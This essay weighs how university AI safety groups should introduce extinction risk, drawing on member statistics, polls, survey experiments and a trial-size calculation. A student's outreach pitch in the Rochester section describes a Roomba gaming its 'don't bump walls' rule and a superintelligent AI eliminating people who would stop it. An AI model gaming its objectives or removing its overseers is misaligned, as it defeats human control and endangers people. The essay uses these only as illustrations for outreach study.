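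He also argues that remedies for deepfakes won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the PauseAI organizer learned from the artists. Whether this matters for a student group depends on what its members go on to do. Someone who joins because of chatbot failures and stays to study how to control AI agents is still working on the right problem. His argument that there may not be years left to ease the public toward the subject is weaker for student groups, because a fellowship needs only a few weeks.

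A commenter who agreed about plain speaking warned against acting as if a belief is obvious when the listener doesn't share it. People then wonder whether you think they're stupid, and they lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious." This commenter tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff." An organizer at a booth can partly show that a claim isn't obvious by saying "a lot of us think" and "we could be wrong."

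### What organizers will put on a poster

In August 2024, around 15 organizers at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, voted on claims about how to run them, including two about frankness.

| Claim | Agree | Disagree | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention x-risk or catastrophic concerns | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |

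The organizers seem to want to mention catastrophe, but their votes against the "doomy" claim don't show that they want to be less than truthful about it, because the claim combines truthfulness with a tone. Someone could vote against it because they think advertising needn't tell the whole truth, because they would rather say the true thing cheerfully, or because they put the risk at 3% and would have to exaggerate to sound doomy. The count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

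It was also a small poll of organizers, and it can't show which posters attract the most people. Workshop participants also voted 9 to 2 in favor of accepting fewer than half of the applicants to an introductory fellowship, which may help explain the result. Unless a poster puts off the people a group most wants, losing some applicants matters less to a group that turns away half of them than to a new group with only six.

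The organizers who wrote up the discussion said the wording could vary a lot, and offered "existential risks," "global catastrophic risks" and "risks from advanced AI" as options. The last is very vague, since it would cover a biased hiring tool if the tool were advanced enough. The Center for AI Safety, in *How to discuss AI Risks*, suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes," and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control." So the Georgia Tech organizer who kept "existential risk" off posters in 2022 could have expressed the same idea without the jargon.

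The Rochester poster falls somewhere in the middle. Its claim about machines smarter than people is the premise of the founders' fear, but its question about whether AI will "be used for good" sounds more like a question about misuse. In *AI safety doesn't have to be weird*, the organizer concedes that this approach doesn't make clear why an EA club cares about AI, and that explaining this would require the extreme case. A commenter there avoids superintelligence at first because listeners get defensive and start arguing about "Will AI be smarter than me?" The Rochester poster led with that idea, apparently without ill effect.

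*An A.I. Safety Presentation at RIT* (Kross, 2023) describes a talk to the university's AI club that covered the basic case for AI safety and answered common objections. Two to three dozen people attended.

A computer science student in the Rochester club also worked out a pitch that moves from a familiar failure to extinction in one conversation. It starts with a Roomba that was told not to bump into walls and learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. The student then argues that a far more intelligent machine with a badly specified goal might realize that people would try to stop it, and get rid of them. The student couldn't remember failing to convince anyone since adopting this pitch, but counted a classmate who said "hmm" among the successes.

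Better evidence comes from a club dinner where another member failed to persuade a newcomer by saying flatly that AI was dangerous, and the student's explanation then convinced the same person. One dinner doesn't prove much, but it fits Hobbhahn's experience that people resist the idea of a catastrophe when they can't see how it would happen. The pitch also passes the honesty test, because the listener learns within minutes what the Roomba story is leading to.

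### A weekend of frank talk

A student can belong to an AI safety group without having heard the full case for catastrophic risk. In *Are we cooked?* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student describes a three-day workshop that the MIT and Harvard groups held in March 2026. There, the student talked for the first time with people who were really "a part" of the AI safety community. The Carnegie Mellon group had little of this kind of discussion, and the student thought this was probably because people there were less inclined to it.

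On the flight out, the student wrote down some views to compare with later. The student thought that companies mainly used the arms race with China to escape regulation, and that the world wouldn't end in five years, so nobody should drop out. On the first evening, Ross Nordby, from Anthropic, asked the audience how likely they thought AI was to kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. The next day, the student talked and thought about AI from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. Many people there expected superintelligence within two to six years.

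The student came to think that there were real reasons to expect AI might soon automate all research, and that maybe working at OpenAI wasn't inherently wrong. The student still planned on graduate school, still wanted strong regulation, and still thought people paid too little attention to dangers that don't involve superintelligence. For the next couple of days the student felt "alone," though the feeling was more reflective than simply depressing, and learned that others who attend these workshops feel the same.

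The Carnegie Mellon student already belonged to a group and had a weekend of researchers to argue with, so the account isn't evidence of how a stranger would react to a poster. It supports the honesty argument, because the student learned that people in the field "really do hold" these views and named safety being "hidden from the rest of the world" as a core issue. If organizers say all this at a first meeting, some newcomers will probably feel alone afterwards too. A freshman who hears it at a club-fair table also won't have the chance to argue about it that the student had on the bus back.

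## What is known about who joins and what changes their minds

The Carnegie Mellon student had joined a group before hearing the full case for catastrophic risk, so hearing it can't be why they joined. A few groups have published numbers on who joins and who stays, and researchers have measured how messages about AI affect people's views. No group seems to have tried two introductions on similar students and compared how many stayed, so all of this evidence is indirect.

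### A broad club at British Columbia

Lucy and Josh founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia for the 2024–25 academic year. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they write that the leaders' concerns ranged from extinction to autonomous weapons to deepfakes. They decided to welcome all of these while emphasizing catastrophic and existential risk.

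The founders of the AI safety group at UBC had hoped to get one to three students excited, but more than 50 people came to the launch event, about 50 took part in programs during the year, and over 150 joined the group's Slack. The founders think one reason was that UBC is socially liberal and many of its students care about bias and fairness, which the group covered. They also mention the boom in chatbots and the university's size (over 60,000 students).

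A consistent majority of members cared mainly about present-day risks rather than extinction. They wanted the group to talk more about the present, which the founders had never intended, and this led to conflict over topics. The group later focused its programs on extreme risks, though the founders aren't sure how well members received the change. They now advise groups that care most about catastrophic risk to start small, make large-scale risks part of the group's culture, and then expand.

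This is a problem for gradual introductions, because a plan to introduce extinction risk in week three assumes that the organizers will still be choosing the topics by then. But UBC wasn't really following such a plan, since it told everyone from the start that the group covered both kinds of risk. Its experience is therefore better evidence of how a group's stated purpose affects newcomers than of how the order of topics does.

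UBC also tried to measure whether its course changed anyone's plans. In the first semester, 32 of 58 applicants got into the technical introductory program. Participants anonymously rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The average rating was 3.41 at the first session, with 22 replies, and 3.69 at the seventh, with 16 replies. The median was 3.5 both times.

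Participants' first and last answers can't be matched, and only 16 people replied at the end, compared with 22 at the start. If those 16 were all among the original 22, the average could have risen from 3.41 to 3.69 without any of them changing their answer, as long as the other six had averaged about 2.7. This is plausible, since people who don't want a career in AI safety are probably the most likely to stop coming. It's also possible that the course persuaded several people and put off several others.

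Josh, who led some of the discussions, didn't get the impression that people were changing their plans. This surprised him, because he had partly expected strong arguments to be enough to change many students' careers. He knows of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and he guesses that the group helped lead at least some of them to that decision. He suggests that others didn't make the change because the jobs seem out of reach, Vancouver has no significant AI safety organizations, and people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. A different first message would not help with the first two problems.

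AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), a Dutch group for students and scholars, says its mission is to make people aware of every kind of harm from AI, whether it has already happened or might happen later. *Practicing Public Outreach* describes the group's weekly blog for general readers, which covers subjects from bias to extinction. The group also replaced its earlier course with a broader one that covers malicious use, accidents and society's dependence on machines as well as the problem of control. On its web page *AISIG's Substack*, the group explains that many respected experts worry mainly about extinction, while others think attention has moved too far from present damage, and that it aims to cover both.

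A membership that cares mostly about bias frustrated the founders at UBC but would suit Groningen's mission. Without figures on what Groningen's members care about, it's hard to say whether the group has had the same conflict. On the EA Forum, AI Safety Initiative Groningen describes itself more narrowly, as a place to discuss potential risks from advanced AI. That description could be aimed at a different audience, but it still mentions the old course, so it may just be out of date.

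Serving a broad audience also takes work. In *mistakes i made running an ai safety student group*, an Oxford organizer recalls trying to appeal to philosophers, economists and engineers all at once, and doing a mediocre job for many audiences instead of an excellent job for one. The organizer was talking about academic disciplines, but a small team that tries to teach both hiring bias and superintelligence could easily have the same problem. Groningen has at least split its course into a technical and a governance version.

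### Who stays at Georgia Tech

Yixiong and Parv describe Georgia Tech's 2024–25 introductory fellowship as "high recall and low precision," because nearly everyone who later became involved had taken part in it, but fewer than 20% of fellows became involved.

The following year, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received 359 applications for its technical and policy fellowships and accepted about 169. Fewer than half of the applications (151) came from undergraduates, and 73 came from people who weren't students. Technical cohorts finished at about half their starting size, and policy cohorts at 85%. More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time roles in AI safety.

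Nearly all of the group's most successful members showed early interest, which suggests that the course mostly finds people who are already receptive. But the group doesn't report how many of the people who drifted away had also shown early interest. Everyone in the course had applied to study AI safety, and if nearly all of them seemed interested at first, early interest doesn't predict much.

The numbers also can't show which opening works better, because Georgia Tech didn't compare different introductions on similar groups of students. If most of those who stay were already receptive, the first message matters less for persuading people than for getting the receptive few to notice it without putting them off. Gradual organizers can argue that talk of extinction puts off some of these students, and direct organizers can argue that a poster about deepfakes gives them no reason to come.

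### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes asking him to elaborate on the argument and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what people thought before and after.

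About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia. They chose a range for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer. The rest varied a good deal with how much they already knew:

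| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little became more worried after an hour of frank talk, and none became less worried. This is some evidence against the fear that newcomers will dismiss extinction risk as absurd, at least when someone explains the reasoning and answers objections.

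These newcomers were unusual, however, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates beforehand were about as high as everyone else's. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 poll of 273 Harvard undergraduates, the kind of people a student group recruits from, in which only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

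The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in one evening, the second time right after a speaker had made clear which answer he favored. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Soares was also evaluating his own talk, with the moderator as his co-author. They acknowledge the self-selection and possible social pressure, and the surveys were anonymous, which helps a little. The surveys didn't measure whether anyone still held the new view a month later or acted on it.

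### Being worried and doing something

The undergraduate poll is two years old, and opinion has moved since. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The commenter on Hobbhahn's post who found the left more receptive to algorithmic bias, and conservatives surprisingly open to existential risk, may have been right at the time, but an organizer on a liberal campus probably shouldn't rely on that observation now.

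Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This suggests that most people are ready to hear about extinction risk.

A test by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, points the other way. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

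Both results can be true. Quinnipiac asked about one worry, and a person can be concerned about survival, jobs and children at once. In the Seismic test, people had to choose between messages. Someone who is very concerned about extinction might still pick the message about jobs, because it's easier to imagine what a petition about jobs would ask for. A theme can also finish last without putting anybody off, since the method only ranks messages against each other.

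The wording of poll questions also affects the answers. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 37% of people chose the middle answer when Pew offered one in its question about AI. Quinnipiac's four options had no neutral middle, so some of the 35% who said they were "somewhat concerned" may not think about the issue much. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the people who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of misuse, and an organizer who wants to talk about loss of control would still have to explain it.

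People may not act on even a strong worry if they think they have to solve the problem alone. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend starting with jobs and children, then linking those concerns to rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. The gradual case also depends on this second step. They didn't test it, and they acknowledge that it might not happen.

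The test is also a rough guide for a student group, which needs a few people to take a course and perhaps change careers rather than many signatures. The study's closest evidence on students comes from people aged 18 to 24, among whom existential risk came fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues count this as another failure, but fourth of six is a middling result.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

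Some critics object to direct introductions because they think talk of extinction makes people care less about the damage AI is already doing. Many of the politics students who feared for their jobs thought so too. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

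One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

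Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

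In all the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. An organizer who mentions extinction at the club fair therefore probably won't make students stop caring about biased hiring tools. This is only weak evidence about distraction on a larger scale, such as whether a university with one grant to give will choose work on superintelligence over a project on discrimination. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than six weeks of discussion.

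Gradual organizers need to know whether learning about present harms makes people take catastrophic risk more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi focus on distraction, but one of their groups read only about immediate harms, and they have published their data. A student who knows some statistics could check whether that group became more worried about existential risk than the control group did. This would be a fairly weak test of the gradual case, but much cheaper than a new experiment.

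### How large a fair trial would have to be

A group could settle part of the argument by randomly assigning newcomers to one of two introductions and counting how many become engaged members. This would be difficult because it would need many newcomers.

Suppose 10% of fellows become engaged after one kind of first session and 20% after the other. The organizers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists (this is called 80% power), and only a 5% chance of announcing a difference if there is none. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

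n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With shares of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196 fellows per arm and 392 in total. Georgia Tech had between 96 and 128 fellows in 2024–25, so the trial would take three to four years at that rate, or a little over two years at the following year's intake.

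Even that estimate is optimistic, because fellows in the same small group influence each other. One excellent discussion leader could turn four fellows into engaged members, whatever the first session covered. If whole groups of seven got the same introduction, and outcomes within a group had a modest correlation of 0.05, each arm would need about 30% more people, or roughly 255.

A trial of publicity has to start with everyone the group invites, because the message changes who applies. Suppose a club emails 1,000 students about deepfakes and another 1,000 about extinction. The deepfake email brings in 100 fellows, of whom 10 stay as members, and the extinction email brings in 40, of whom 8 stay. The extinction email has twice the retention rate among fellows, 20% against 10%, but it produces slightly fewer members from the same number of invitations.

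Most people ignore emails from clubs, so the shares are much smaller when counted this way. Telling 1% from 2% takes 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 students per arm. A large university has enough students for that, and extra emails cost almost nothing. But the trial would need about 69 engaged members, 23 from one message and 46 from the other. Georgia Tech gained at most about 25 in 2024–25, so several groups would probably have to run the trial together.

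Counting applications instead would give an answer sooner, since about 430 students per arm are enough to distinguish a 5% application rate from a 10% rate. But in the example, the deepfake email would draw 100 applications, compared with 40 for the other email, and bring in only two more members than the other email would.
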